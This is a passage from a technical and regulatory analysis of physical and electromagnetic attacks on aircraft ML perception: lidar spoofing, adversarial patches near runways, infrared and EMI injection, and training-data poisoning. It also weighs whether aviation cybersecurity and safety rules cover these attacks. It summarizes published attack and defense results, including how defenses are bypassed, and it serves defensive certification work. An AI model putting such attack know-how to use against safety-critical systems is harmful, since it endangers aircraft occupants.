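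According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the best attacks by then could remove nearly all the lidar points in an 80-degree sector or falsify 99% of those in an 83-degree sector, about 7,000 points. *SLAMSpoof* attacked the way a moving vehicle locates itself by matching lidar scans, causing position errors of more than 4.2 meters, wider than a typical traffic lane. The attack was less reliable where many real features helped the vehicle locate itself. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame much of this difficulty by changing the false points over time to mimic consistent motion.

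These attackers do not need a copy of the detector. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of simulated lidar attacks for testing detectors, assumes an attacker beside the road who knows only the lidar's published scan pattern. It notes that standard cybersecurity defenses have difficulty detecting such an attack because it acts on the physical measurement.

False points do not always cause an accident. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks through to the vehicle's behavior, links the removal of an object from the sensed scene to a collision when the attack is nearly continuous and the vehicle relies mainly on its lidar. Keeping a laser on a sensor approaching at 140 knots should be considerably harder than keeping it on a slow car's, but these road experiments do not measure the difference.

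A mirror can produce some of the same effects without emitting anything. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to redirect a lidar's own pulses, which hid real objects and created false ones. The tests were at low speed in clear weather.

Cameras are also vulnerable to light that people cannot see. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports consistently high success with near-infrared light, including attacks that made a detector give a particular wrong answer. A pilot looking at the same scene would not see the pattern.

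### Electromagnetic energy in the sensor's electronics

An attacker can also disturb the circuits that measure a scene without changing the scene itself. Intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI) is the malicious use of electromagnetic energy to disrupt, confuse or damage electronics. In a camera, it can add a false voltage to a pixel's signal before the sensor converts that signal to a number.

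Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, injected electromagnetic signals into image sensors to put rainbow-colored bands into camera images. The bands survived the camera's normal image processing and caused object detectors to make serious errors. Digital integrity checks did not detect the bands.

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial lidar systems. Electromagnetic interference disturbed points, added false ones, removed real ones and turned a lidar off. The internal parts were vulnerable despite strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility, which checks that equipment works among ordinary interference rather than against a signal tuned to a particular circuit.

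The effect depends heavily on the sensor and its surroundings, which makes both the attack and a general defense harder to develop. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) says that cameras had no effective defense and proposes a detector that needs no extra hardware.

### Defenses, and attackers who know about them

A defense that stops existing attacks may fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker designs a new pattern to defeat that defense. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defenses using 94 types of patches and 94,000 images. It measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The table shows some of the digital results for detecting people.

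| Defense | Average precision under attack | Time per image | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | None | Not applicable |
| NutNet | 77 | 0.07 seconds | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76 | About 32 seconds | Largely unaffected |
| LGS | 72 | 0.8 seconds | Bypassed fairly easily with smoother patches |
| SAC | 61 | 0.04 seconds | Easily bypassed |
| Zmask | 57 | 0.4 seconds | Relatively robust |
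| DIFFender | 56 | 12 seconds | Less affected than NutNet |

None of these defenses is accurate, fast and robust at the same time. On the researchers' equipment, PAD would process only two images during the final 77 seconds of an approach. Faster hardware would help, but a landing system would need a very large speedup.

Patches that resemble ordinary pictures are weaker, but the defenses also help less against them. Without any defense, the detectors scored 71 to 73 against two such types, and NutNet improved this by only 7 to 10 points. Retraining the defenses on the new, larger set of patches raised scores by about 15 points on average, but the gains varied widely. Against one type of patch that was absent from the training set, SAC's score rose from 4 to 71, while another defense's rose only from 18 to 22.

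Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 meters, producing 540 frames. Defenses that did well in digital tests generally did well on these frames too. The exception was PAD, which often mistook people for patches and removed them, and a similar mistake during an aircraft's approach could remove the runway from the image.

Certified defenses offer a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can change the model's answer, but those limits are narrow. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that one method, PatchCleanser, classified 83.9% of normal images correctly but could guarantee correct results for only 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) notes that most tests of certified detection use a single square patch.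 An attacker near a runway could use several patches of any shape. Zheng and colleagues found that the computation required by one certified method rises exponentially with the number of patches.

Lidar makers have tried marking their pulses so the receiver can reject others. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have defeated commercial lidars that mark pulses by timing alone. Its chip adds a second kind of mark and protected 73% of the points under attack. Existing defenses failed against near-infrared attacks on cameras, and the researchers proposed a detector built for those attacks. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, reached up to 99% against them.

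Comparing the sensor with an independent source avoids some of these problems because the attacker must deceive both. In the boat study, radar would still track a vessel that a patch had hidden from the camera, and the mismatch would signal a problem. Nagata and colleagues compared lidar positions with motion estimated from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and do not depend on the view outside. Their method detected the spoofing and reduced the position error.

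Comparing sensors works less well if they often disagree even without an attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* points out that a lidar may correctly detect an object that a camera misses in poor light, so a system that ignores every mismatch could ignore a real obstacle, while one that trusts the lidar may brake for a reflection. A landing system has a similar choice when the camera and the stored runway coordinates disagree. Abandoning the landing is usually safe, but it would let an attacker succeed if they only wanted to close a runway in fog.

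## Deciding which sensor attacks the definition covers

The published definition of intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI) can be read narrowly or broadly. Under the narrow reading, IUEI covers only attacks through files, networks and data connections. The broad reading also includes signals that make a sensor produce false data. No regulator or standards committee appears to have published a decision on which reading applies to cameras, lidar or learned detectors. The results below are therefore an interpretation of the wording, and an authority could disagree.

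### What authorities and researchers have published

EASA comes closest to a ruling in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. There EASA applies AMC 20-42 to airborne systems that contain machine learning, adapted to the peculiarities of the technique. AMC 20-42 concerns protection from IUEI, so an attack that belongs in its assessment is presumably IUEI. EASA suggests that applicants consider three kinds of attack:

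- evasion, in which the attacker looks for small changes to the algorithm's inputs that greatly change its outputs;
- poisoning, in which the attacker alters data to change how the algorithm behaves;
- "oracle" attacks, in which the attacker submits chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare a more harmful attack.

The printed pattern by the runway looks like evasion because it changes the detector's output by changing its input. Altering image data on the cable from the camera also changes the input, and that is IUEI on any reading of the definition. EASA's description of evasion does not distinguish between these two attacks, so an applicant could argue that protecting the cable is enough. The description also mentions small perturbations, whereas a printed pattern is a large change to a small part of the image. EASA presents all this as something an applicant "could address",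 in a concept paper and not in an adopted means of compliance.

EASA's formal rulemaking on AI has not filled the gap. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, gives guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA planned a second for 2026. According to minutes of the DO-326A committee's December 2025 meeting, published by RTCA (2026), the current proposal "does not cover cybersecurity" and the second would add no information security requirements. EASA was considering how to adapt security for machine learning, specifically what work to do on data sets. That work would help against corrupted training data but not against sensor spoofing, such as with a pattern in the grass.

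The FAA still describes the problem in terms of connections. Its stated reason for the June 2026 special conditions on the Boeing 757-200, reproduced by the aircraft repair station trade association ARSA (2026), is that a new digital architecture allows "access from external network sources" to electronics that used to be isolated. A camera wired into a closed landing system adds no such access. According to RTCA's June 2025 minutes, Varun Khanna of the FAA put it slightly more broadly, saying that special conditions apply when a change creates new entry points, but he did not explain whether a lens is an entry point.

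A ruling on which sensor attacks the definition covers could still come from several places. The FAA's AC 20-200 and EASA's AMC 20-42 are both under revision, and an American rulemaking committee on aviation cybersecurity has a working group on emerging technology. That committee's recommendations are due in December 2026, according to RTCA's September 2025 minutes. ER-042, a collection of answers that Papageorgiou announced in July 2026, is meant to help companies interpret the standards consistently, so a manufacturer with a copy could check whether it addresses sensors.

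Researchers are much more willing to treat a deceived sensor as a security problem, though none of the papers cited here settles whether it counts as IUEI. *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (Davidson, Wu and colleagues) describes a drone's sensors as a "vector for adversarial control" because an attacker can manipulate the surroundings they observe. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) classifies poisoning, adversarial and evasion attacks as "data manipulation". However, *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024) separates deceptive inputs, such as a sticker on a stop sign, from "traditional integrity violations" of the model itself. Someone who reads the IUEI definition narrowly would make the same distinction.

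Standards outside aviation avoid the difficulty by naming the attack. The iTeh Standards catalog entry for *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, mentions corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists adversarial machine learning among the vulnerabilities of self-driving cars. However, calling something a cybersecurity threat doesn't make it IUEI. GAO counts jamming as a cybersecurity threat in its September 2026 report, but the definition of IUEI explicitly excludes it.

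### The case for the narrow reading

A supporter of the narrow reading would argue that the definition requires an unauthorized act, and that an unwelcome result does not make an act unauthorized. A lens has no access control, and its designer built it to admit light from everything in front of it, so everyone in view already has access. A farmer who lays a printed sheet on his own field is using his own land, and no rule requires him to ask an airline what its cameras may see. Even if he trespasses on the airport to lay the sheet, he has entered the airport without permission, not the aircraft's systems.

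The next argument concerns what the attacker acts on. DO-326A protects "electronic information" and electronic interfaces, and a sheet of paper is neither. The later versions dropped the word "electronic", but reading them to include the scene in front of the sensor would have absurd results, because parking a truck beside the runway or mowing the grass in stripes would count as modifying information. The threat's name still contains "electronic", and the simplest way to respect that word is to begin the protection where the data begins. At the June 2025 meeting, one participant similarly proposed that hardware, for cybersecurity purposes, should mean anything that processes digital data. The committee left hardware definitions for a later revision.

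Finally, the definition excludes physical attacks. A laser, a radio transmitter and a heater all act on a sensor physically, by putting energy into it. Jamming works the same way, and DO-326A excludes it. It would be strange to exclude radio noise but include a beam of light. A patch that emits nothing is even more clearly physical, since it is an object that someone carries to a place and puts down.

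The rule grew out of concern about connected aircraft, which supports the narrow reading. A company applying that reading is therefore doing what the rule-writers had in mind. It also knows when its assessment is complete, because the ports and radio links on an aircraft can all be listed, unlike the objects that might one day appear in front of a lens.

### The case for the broad reading

A supporter of the broad reading would focus on the sensor's output. A camera, lidar or satellite receiver turns energy into electronic information, and the aircraft acts on that information. Someone who deliberately makes it false has given the aircraft false data without authorization. DO-356A expressly includes "forged data" and does not require the forger to use a wired connection.

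Sensor researchers describe the harm in the same terms. *SoK*, a survey of analog sensor security by Yan, Shin and colleagues, describes how sound, radio energy and lasers can influence or even control a sensor's output. It describes the harm as a loss of "availability and integrity" in that output, two of the three classic aims of information security.

The definition could also cover a sensor attack because it includes external systems. A laser and its timing electronics form a system outside the aircraft that affects a system inside it. The FAA's main text includes "the effects of external systems on aircraft systems" and does not require the two to be connected.

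The broad reader would also argue from what the exclusions omit. The 2014 definition was written with knowledge of radio attacks and deliberately excludes jamming, but it does not mention spoofing. It could have excluded every hostile signal, and an applicant should not add an exclusion that it does not contain.

The FAA's special conditions generally require applicants to show protection from unauthorized access. The FAA also describes a separate requirement to prevent malicious changes and "all adverse impacts" to equipment, systems and networks needed for safe operation. An attack that makes a landing detector stop detecting the runway has an adverse impact, even if nobody has gained access to the detector.

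### Testing the arguments

The argument from permission is weaker than it seems because the definition attaches permission to each act, and permission to be in view of a camera doesn't include permission to disrupt it. Martini's malformed flight plan misuses an interface that accepts plans from outside. By analogy, a landing camera accepts images to find a runway, and a person who designs an image to defeat that purpose uses the camera without authorization.

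The argument is even weaker for lidar, which is meant to receive only the echoes of its own pulses, whereas a camera is meant to receive light from any source. An outsider who sends imitation echoes therefore has no permission to do so. If the manufacturer has marked the pulses so that the receiver can reject others, copying the mark is very close to using a stolen password.

The argument about information depends on where the data first becomes false. A lidar under attack records a distance to something that is not there, so the measurement itself is false. With a printed patch, the sensor data is true, and the first error is the detector's conclusion that there is no runway. To call that "modification of information", someone who reads the definition broadly must say that the attacker modified an answer that had not yet been calculated.

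False data is also not enough on its own to make an attack an electronic interaction. An airliner measures its speed partly with small tubes that face the airflow. If someone tapes over one, the aircraft's computers receive false airspeed data, yet hardly anyone would call the tape an electronic interaction. A defender of the broad reading can fairly answer that this is a physical attack on the aircraft, and so excluded for another reason, but the broad reading then depends on defining "physical attack" narrowly.

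There are good grounds for treating sensor spoofing as an electronic attack rather than a physical one. Every wireless network attack puts radio energy into an antenna, and nobody excludes a false Wi-Fi message for that reason, so the use of energy does not make an attack physical. An attack is physical if it works through the strength of the energy, as jamming does, and electronic if it works through how the receiver interprets it, as a false GPS signal or a well-timed laser pulse does. The FAA's examples of physical security problems also support this reading, because they all involve people with physical access to the aircraft, which someone with a laser outside the airport fence does not have.

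All this assumes the wording "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming". The FAA's footnote has "such as" in place of "or", which makes jamming one example of a physical attack and so favors excluding spoofing from the definition. The failure to mention spoofing is then much weaker evidence that the definition covers it, because a list of examples need not be complete. Spoofing is the attack most similar to jamming and may use the same transmitter, frequency and antenna. Aiming a laser at a lidar is only slightly less similar.

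Supporters of the broad reading can still say that spoofing works differently from jamming, and that only attacks resembling jamming in the relevant way count as physical attacks. But under this wording they have to explain why spoofing is not a physical attack, whereas under the other wording supporters of the narrow reading had to explain why it was.

### Results for the seven cases

The table applies both readings. The last column keeps the broad reading but uses the footnote's "such as".

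| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Broad reading with "such as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file altered through a maintenance laptop | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Training data corrupted before certification | Covered if someone altered stored files without permission | Covered in most forms | Covered in most forms |
| Counterfeit navigation signal | Excluded | Covered | Doubtful |
| Laser pulses injected into a lidar | Excluded | Covered | Probably excluded |
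| Electromagnetic energy altering camera data | Excluded | Covered, except under DO-356A | Excluded |
| Printed patch by the runway | Excluded | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| Heat source imitating a target | Excluded | Covered only if the source counts as a system | Probably excluded |

Modifying the model file satisfies every part of the definition, because a person acts without permission to change electronic information through an electronic interface. The definition applies even though the file contains trained numbers instead of handwritten rules.

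Whether the definition covers corrupted training data depends on how the attacker corrupted it. Suppose an attacker breaks into the supplier's server and shifts the runway markings in 2,000 training pictures. That is unauthorized modification of electronic information, and it can later affect the aircraft even if the aircraft has not yet been built. EASA summarizes IUEI as interaction with "on-board" systems, which suggests that the definition excludes this attack. But EASA's concept paper includes data poisoning in the security assessment, and that is better evidence because the paper deals with machine learning directly.

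Suppose the attacker uploads doctored pictures to a public collection, and the supplier downloads them. The attacker had permission to upload and the supplier chose to download, so someone reading the definition narrowly could conclude that there was no unauthorized access. The pictures are forged data under DO-356A, and the broad reading covers them.

In a third version, the attacker lays printed sheets beside several runways before a survey aircraft photographs the runways for the training set. The detector may learn to associate runways with the sheets and fail to detect runways that have none. Every photograph is accurate and correctly labeled, and nobody has touched the supplier's computers, so this version belongs with the printed patch, although an engineer would still call it poisoning.

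GPS spoofing could be excluded under a narrow reading of the definition, because the signal format is public and DO-326A's scope omits GPS as a service. The broad reading has better support for GPS than for any other outside signal, because the FAA's list of vulnerability sources includes GPS digital data. Even with the "such as" wording, an applicant would struggle to argue to the FAA that a falsified GPS message is a physical attack. It is less clear whether the definition covers spoofing that changes only the signal's timing.

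Lidar spoofing closely fits the idea of forged data because, in research on cars, the attacker adds or changes particular values, as someone editing a file would. Power Systems Design, a trade magazine, describes work at Duke University in which a laser adds false points to a car's lidar data. According to Miroslav Pajic, one of the engineers, a few points ahead of or behind an object's true position can lead the car to make dangerous decisions. A separate survey, also titled *SoK*, identifies moving an obstacle's apparent position as a threat that earlier research had not explored, and demonstrates it on recorded driving data.

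But no aviation authority has named lidar data as a source of vulnerability, whereas the FAA has named GPS. An applicant who includes lidar spoofing has the stronger textual argument because the definition uses "or", but has little other support for including it.

Injecting electromagnetic energy into a camera changes electronic information more directly than the other sensor attacks do, because the image no longer matches the light that entered the lens. It is not jamming in the usual sense, because a camera does not rely on a radio signal. The broad reading of the DO-326A definition therefore covers it.

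Yet DO-356A excludes "electromagnetic disturbance", a term engineers use for false voltages caused by an outside field. Someone who reads the definition broadly could argue that the term covers only crude interference, but nothing in the published wording supports that limit. Most companies use both documents and would have to choose which definition applies before deciding whether this attack is covered. If the committee adopted the suggestion that hardware means anything that processes digital data, the attack might also be excluded because it acts on the voltage before the camera converts it to a number.

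### Emitters and passive objects

Because the definition includes external systems, the broad reading depends on what the attacker uses. In aviation engineering, a system is normally a set of parts that work together to perform a function, which describes a projector but not a sheet of paper.

Suppose someone projects a pattern onto the grass beside a runway at night. On another night, someone paints the same pattern on a sheet and lays it in the same place under the airport's lights. The camera records nearly the same image, and the detector loses the runway on both approaches. Under the broad reading, the projector is an external system that affects an aircraft system, so the first attack may be IUEI. The painted sheet involves no external system, and the second attack probably is not. (DO-326A's phrase "logical effects" makes even the projector doubtful, because its effect reaches the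 aircraft as light and not as data or commands.)

An attacker could also break into the computer of a digital billboard near the approach and display the pattern there. This attack involves unauthorized access, modified electronic information and an external system that affects the aircraft. Even someone who holds the narrow reading would have difficulty excluding it, although the aircraft's camera cannot distinguish it from the other attacks.

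An applicant could try to avoid this result by asking whether the sensor's measurement is false, and ignoring whether the attacker used an emitter. The two tests often disagree:

| | The measurement is false | The measurement is accurate and the detector errs |
|---|---|---|
| Emitter | Laser pulses at a lidar, counterfeit GPS signal | Projected pattern, heater |
| Passive object | Mirror in front of a lidar | Printed patch, sheet warmed by the sun |

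A test for false measurements treats the projector and the painted sheet the same way, by excluding both. It would include a mirror that misdirects a lidar's own pulses, though the test for external systems would not. Both tests exclude the printed patch. To include it, a broad reading of the definition would have to cover anything deliberately placed outside the aircraft that leads its software to a wrong conclusion. That rule gives sensible results for safety, but it relies almost entirely on the argument about unauthorized use of the lens. The words "electronic" and "system" would then have very little effect on what the definition covers.

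For small airplanes, a change in the recognized standards may make the patch more likely to be excluded. According to the September 2025 minutes, EASA's revision of AMC 20-42 is to recognize ASTM F3532, which starts with a check for external connections, for the three lower certification levels.

The heat source is harder to classify than the patch because it emits energy but may be very simple. An aircraft might use an infrared detector to find the hot exhaust of other aircraft and avoid them. If someone put a heater on a hilltop, the detector could report an aircraft ahead and the autopilot would turn away. If the heater is an electric panel with a controller that reproduces the temperature and flicker of an engine, someone who reads the definition broadly can reasonably call it an external system. A barrel of burning wood could have the same effect on a less discriminating detector, but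 calling it a system would stretch the meaning of the word a long way.

In both cases the infrared camera correctly detects something hot on the hill, so the test for false measurements excludes both. The definition also requires intent. A farmer burning straw on the same hilltop could cause the same unnecessary turn, but that would not be intentional interaction with an aircraft. The manufacturer has to address the farmer's fire in its ordinary safety analysis, however it reads the definition for a fire meant to affect the aircraft.

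## Covering excluded attacks under other requirements

Even if an authority agrees that the printed patch is not IUEI, the patch might defeat the manufacturer's landing detector. Another requirement may then apply, most obviously section 25.1309, because losing track of the runway has the same effect on the aircraft whatever the cause.

### Safety analysis and deliberate acts

The current guidance on this section is the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It has applicants account for external events, which begin outside the airplane, such as gusts, bird strikes and runway conditions. But the definition excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts", which presumably include laying a sheet in the grass to spoil landings.

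The circular also lists DO-326 and DO-356 as related documents. An applicant could therefore cite published text both to exclude the patch from the security assessment because it is physical and to exclude it from the safety assessment because it is deliberate.

FAA engineers have some room to object because the circular is guidance, not law, and the FAA may ask for more substantiation if it learns that following the circular would not lead to compliance. The applicant could answer that section 25.1309 concerns failures and has never covered sabotage.

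It is also debatable whether a deceived detector has failed. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence, including a malfunction, after which a part no longer functions as intended. Development errors, such as a mistake in the requirements, can cause failures but are not failures themselves. A detector that processes an image exactly as it was trained to, and reports no runway, has no broken part. Its weakness looks more like a development error. For complex systems, the FAA expects applicants to limit such errors through disciplined development, with more rigor where the effects would be worse.

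### Putting an attack into the calculation

Suppose an applicant ignores the exclusion and includes the attack in the probability analysis. The airplane has two detectors, and each misses the runway on one approach in 1,000. If they miss independently, both miss on 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one approach in a million. Now suppose someone attempts an attack on one approach in 100,000, and 30% of the attempts defeat both detectors. The general formula is:

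probability that both miss = (1 − a) × p² + a × s

Here a is the share of approaches under attack, p is each detector's ordinary miss rate, and s is the share of attacks that defeat both detectors. Per million approaches, the attacks add 3 double misses to the 1 that ordinary misses produce, for a total of about 4.

Each detector already misses 1,000 times per million approaches, and the attacks raise that to between 1,003 and 1,010. An airline that monitored each detector separately would probably see nothing unusual, even though double misses had quadrupled.

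The earlier illustration rated a lost runway as major, which allows about 10 occurrences per million flight hours. For a failure that matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA calculates a probability per flight and divides it by one hour. Assuming one approach per flight, the limit here is therefore about 10 occurrences per million approaches. The table keeps the 30% success rate and changes only how often someone attempts an attack.

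| Approaches under attack | Double misses per million caused by attacks | Total per million | Within the limit of about 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 301 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03 | 1.03 | Yes |

The design passes if attackers target fewer than about one approach in 33,000 and fails if they target more. Nobody can defend an estimate of the attack rate on either side of that threshold. The FAA wants applicants to justify their assumptions and, where they can't validate a critical one, to add a safety margin or show that the uncertainty does not change the conclusion. An applicant can't show that here, because the design passes or fails depending on the attack rate assumed.

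The circular's appendix gives probabilities that applicants may use without further justification. A headwind above 25 knots during takeoff and landing has a probability of one in 100 flights, and a fire in a cargo compartment about four in 100 million. The appendix does not list attacks, and an applicant may propose a figure for an unlisted condition only with statistically valid data or supporting service experience. No such record exists for attacks on landing cameras. Even a long period without attacks would not be a reliable basis for a figure because attacks, unlike wind, may become more common after someone publishes a method for producing them.

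Without a defensible attack rate, the cautious choice is to assume that every approach is under attack. The FAA normally has applicants use a probability of 1 for conditions the airplane is designed to meet, such as landing in very poor visibility. With a = 1, both detectors miss on 300,000 approaches per million. That figure is useless as a forecast, but it measures how often an attack works, which is much closer to a level of threat than how often people attack.

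The limit is far stricter, at one in a billion, when the detectors report a wrong position without a warning, because that could be catastrophic. Even with only one attempt per 100,000 approaches, fewer than one attack in 10,000 could be allowed to succeed. To support that figure with about 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 30,000 independent attack attempts without a success, and the result would be weak evidence about a new kind of pattern.

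### What the safety analysis still covers

Section 25.1309 also requires that no single failure result in a catastrophic condition, regardless of probability. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. Two copies of the same detector viewing the same grass are unlikely to fail independently.

Nearly the same image could occur without an attack. Suppose a farmer covers a field beside the runway with strips of white plastic to warm the soil, and both detectors place the runway too far to the left. Because the farmer meant no harm, this is an ordinary external event. The FAA names events outside the airplane as a possible common cause of failure, so the manufacturer has to address it.

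The remedy might be a second detector of a different type or a comparison with stored runway coordinates. Either could also help against a sheet that someone prints to cause the same error. A manufacturer can therefore gain some protection from attacks by doing work that section 25.1309 clearly requires.

The protection is incomplete because the two problems call for different tests. For the farmer's plastic, engineers would collect unusual but natural scenes and check that the detectors do not make the same mistake, but they would not test scenes designed to deceive the detectors. The rule on normal operation does not fill this gap. It covers outside conditions the airplane can reasonably expect to meet, and the FAA limits their severity to what certification standards and precedent establish. No such standard appears to exist for hostile scenes.

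When applicants rely on the crew as another protection, as they often do, the FAA has them verify that the sensors and logic behind a warning always detect the situation, whatever its cause. Crews can deal with a missing runway, since abandoning a landing is a normal operation that occurs on about seven flights in 10,000. But they may get no warning of a wrong position that looks valid. If the warning depends on the two detectors disagreeing, a pattern that shifts both detectors' answers by the same amount will not trigger it.

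### Protection against strong radio fields

High-intensity radiated fields (HIRF) are strong radio fields produced by radars, broadcasting stations and other transmitters. The final rule in the Federal Register (2007) concerns systems whose failure would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The applicant must show that exposure to specified fields does not adversely affect those systems' functions, either during the exposure or afterward.

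This rule avoids the attempt-rate problem because the applicant assumes that exposure happens. FAA's *The Certification of Aircraft Electrical and Electronic Systems* (2024) explains that the severity of a failure determines how demanding the tests are. The failure of an automatic flight control system may be catastrophic during an automatic landing but only hazardous in cruise, and the applicant must use the worse case. A detector that guides automatic landings in poor visibility would therefore belong in the most demanding category, level A.

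Testing proceeds roughly as follows for such a system:

1. The applicant finds out how much the airframe weakens the outside field. At 2 to 6 GHz, the standard outside field for airplanes peaks at 3,000 volts per meter. If the airframe reduces it by a factor of ten, the laboratory test uses 300.
2. Engineers connect the system as it will be installed and run it with its sensors and displays.
3. They inject current into the wiring at frequencies up to 400 MHz and expose the equipment to radiated fields above 100 MHz, so the two methods overlap.
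4. They compare any disturbance with pass and fail criteria that the FAA has approved beforehand.

Misleading information counts as a malfunction in these tests, even if the equipment keeps running. HIRF protection could therefore cover some attacks that inject electromagnetic energy into a camera's circuits, depending on what the applicant checks. A camera that produces colored bands will pass if the applicant checks only that images keep arriving, but it may fail if the applicant checks the reported runway position.

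Even a careful HIRF test would not represent every deliberate electromagnetic attack. The specified fields are based on known kinds of transmitters, not on someone tuning a signal to one circuit, as in the lidar experiments. The engineers may test only the modulation, or signal pattern, to which the system is most sensitive, which brings the test closer to such an attack but doesn't make them equivalent.

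HIRF is nearly irrelevant to the other sensor attacks. The specified fields extend from 10 kHz to 40 GHz, and the frequency of visible light is about ten thousand times the upper limit. A laser pulse, a heater and a projected pattern are outside that range, and the printed patch emits nothing. A counterfeit GPS signal is within the range, but it is weak and correctly formatted. The FAA defines immunity as the ability to keep performing the intended function acceptably in the presence of radio fields. A spoofed receiver can have no electrical fault and still calculate the wrong position.

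The European guidance is EASA's *AMC 20-158 Aircraft Electrical and Electronic System High-Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF) Protection*. The engineering guide that supports both authorities' documents is SAE International's *ARP5583B Guide to Certification of Aircraft in a High-Intensity Radiated Field (HIRF)*, revised on 8 June 2026. The FAA's circular still cites the previous edition and tells applicants to confirm that the FAA accepts a later one. The new edition's published scope doesn't mention deliberate attacks.

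### EASA's guidance and proposed rules on AI

EASA's concept paper on machine learning is more promising because it names evasion, the kind of attack the printed patch most resembles. The paper has separate guidance for safety assessment and information security. Under its three main security objectives, applicants should identify security risks that affect safety, including those specific to machine learning and its data sets. They should also document how they will mitigate these risks and verify that the mitigation works.

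These objectives refer to ED-202A only indirectly, through AMC 20-42. That is still a problem for an applicant who has just excluded the patch under ED-202A's definition of IUEI, because on a strict reading of the concept paper, the same definition applies and the patch is excluded again. On a more generous reading, EASA would not have listed evasion if it wanted applicants to ignore every case that begins outside the aircraft.

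The paper's technical objectives may be more useful, because they don't depend on who created the scene. They have applicants check that a trained model remains stable under small changes to its inputs and robust in adverse conditions. A manufacturer could include deceptive patterns in those tests without first proving that they are a security threat. The manufacturer and EASA would still have to agree on how many patterns are enough.

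The proposed rules do not yet improve on this, because a manufacturer cannot yet use the first proposal to get a landing detector approved. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates that proposal to 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation, which would have ended around 10 February 2026. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the planned second proposal would put the generic framework into the regulations for each part of aviation.

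The proposal does have a connection to adversarial inputs, because EASA says it responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 15 in that section covers cybersecurity and includes adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should address where appropriate. The draft European standard prEN 18282, as iTeh Standards summarizes it, uses very similar language: "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake". That phrase doesn't require a data connection, so it covers the printed patch more clearly than any version of the IUEI definition does.

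But the Act does not impose Article 15 directly on aircraft makers. It requires the EU to take the section containing Article 15 into account when writing aviation rules, so the protection applies to a landing detector only if those rules include it. If EASA still plans to leave cybersecurity out of both proposals, neither text has an obvious place for the wording on adversarial examples.

EASA could change this without starting a new rulemaking. An EASA document that appears to be the terms of reference lists Part-IS, the EU's aviation information security regulation, among the affected regulations. It also allows changes to all related certification specifications and means of compliance, which is broad enough to include AMC 20-42. But Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the first proposal as "technology-independent" and emphasizes transparency and human oversight. A text that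 general is unlikely to specify what a camera should withstand.

### The joint standard for machine learning

SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a process standard for aircraft products that contain machine learning, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The first edition is meant for models, like the runway detector, that are trained on labeled data before installation and do not learn in service. Developers would follow it alongside the existing standards for aircraft systems and software when they specify, train and verify a model.

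The committees were still drafting it in 2025, and an applicant should ask either organization whether a final edition is now available. The FAA's 2024 circular lists the older development standards as related documents but not this one, so an American applicant would need the FAA's agreement to rely on even a published edition.

Public descriptions of the draft don't give an exact requirement on adversarial inputs or make clear whether the text refers to ED-202A. The standard will probably help with the farmer's plastic, because developers who must describe the scenes a model will meet and show that their data represent them are more likely to notice missing kinds of ground cover. It would be risky to assume the same evidence covers a scene someone designed to be missing from the data. A manufacturer that intends to use the standard to cover the printed patch should identify the requirement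 it relies on and include the attack in its verification plan.

### How the car industry divides the problem

Car makers also separate safety from security, but their security rules depend less on electronic connections. UN Regulation 155, which governs cybersecurity approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it, requires manufacturers to consider a list of threats in an annex. The list expressly includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The annex also lists interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and spoofed satellite navigation messages.

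Like tape over an airspeed tube, the magnet makes a sensor report something false without a program, protocol or network, yet the car regulation treats it as a cybersecurity threat. The regulation lists the magnet under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems and pairs it with measures to prevent and detect unauthorized access. Those measures may stop someone from reaching the gearbox, but they can't keep a patterned sheet of paper out of a camera's view, and the regulation does not mention that attack.

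ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, gives car makers a method for assessing such threats. They identify what needs protection, the harm an attack could cause, the possible attack paths and how feasible each one is. None of its requirements single out sensor spoofing, but it defines an attack path as a set of deliberate actions, without separately mentioning an interface as ED-202 does. A car maker can therefore list the correctness of the camera's output as something to protect and treat laying the patch as an attack path.

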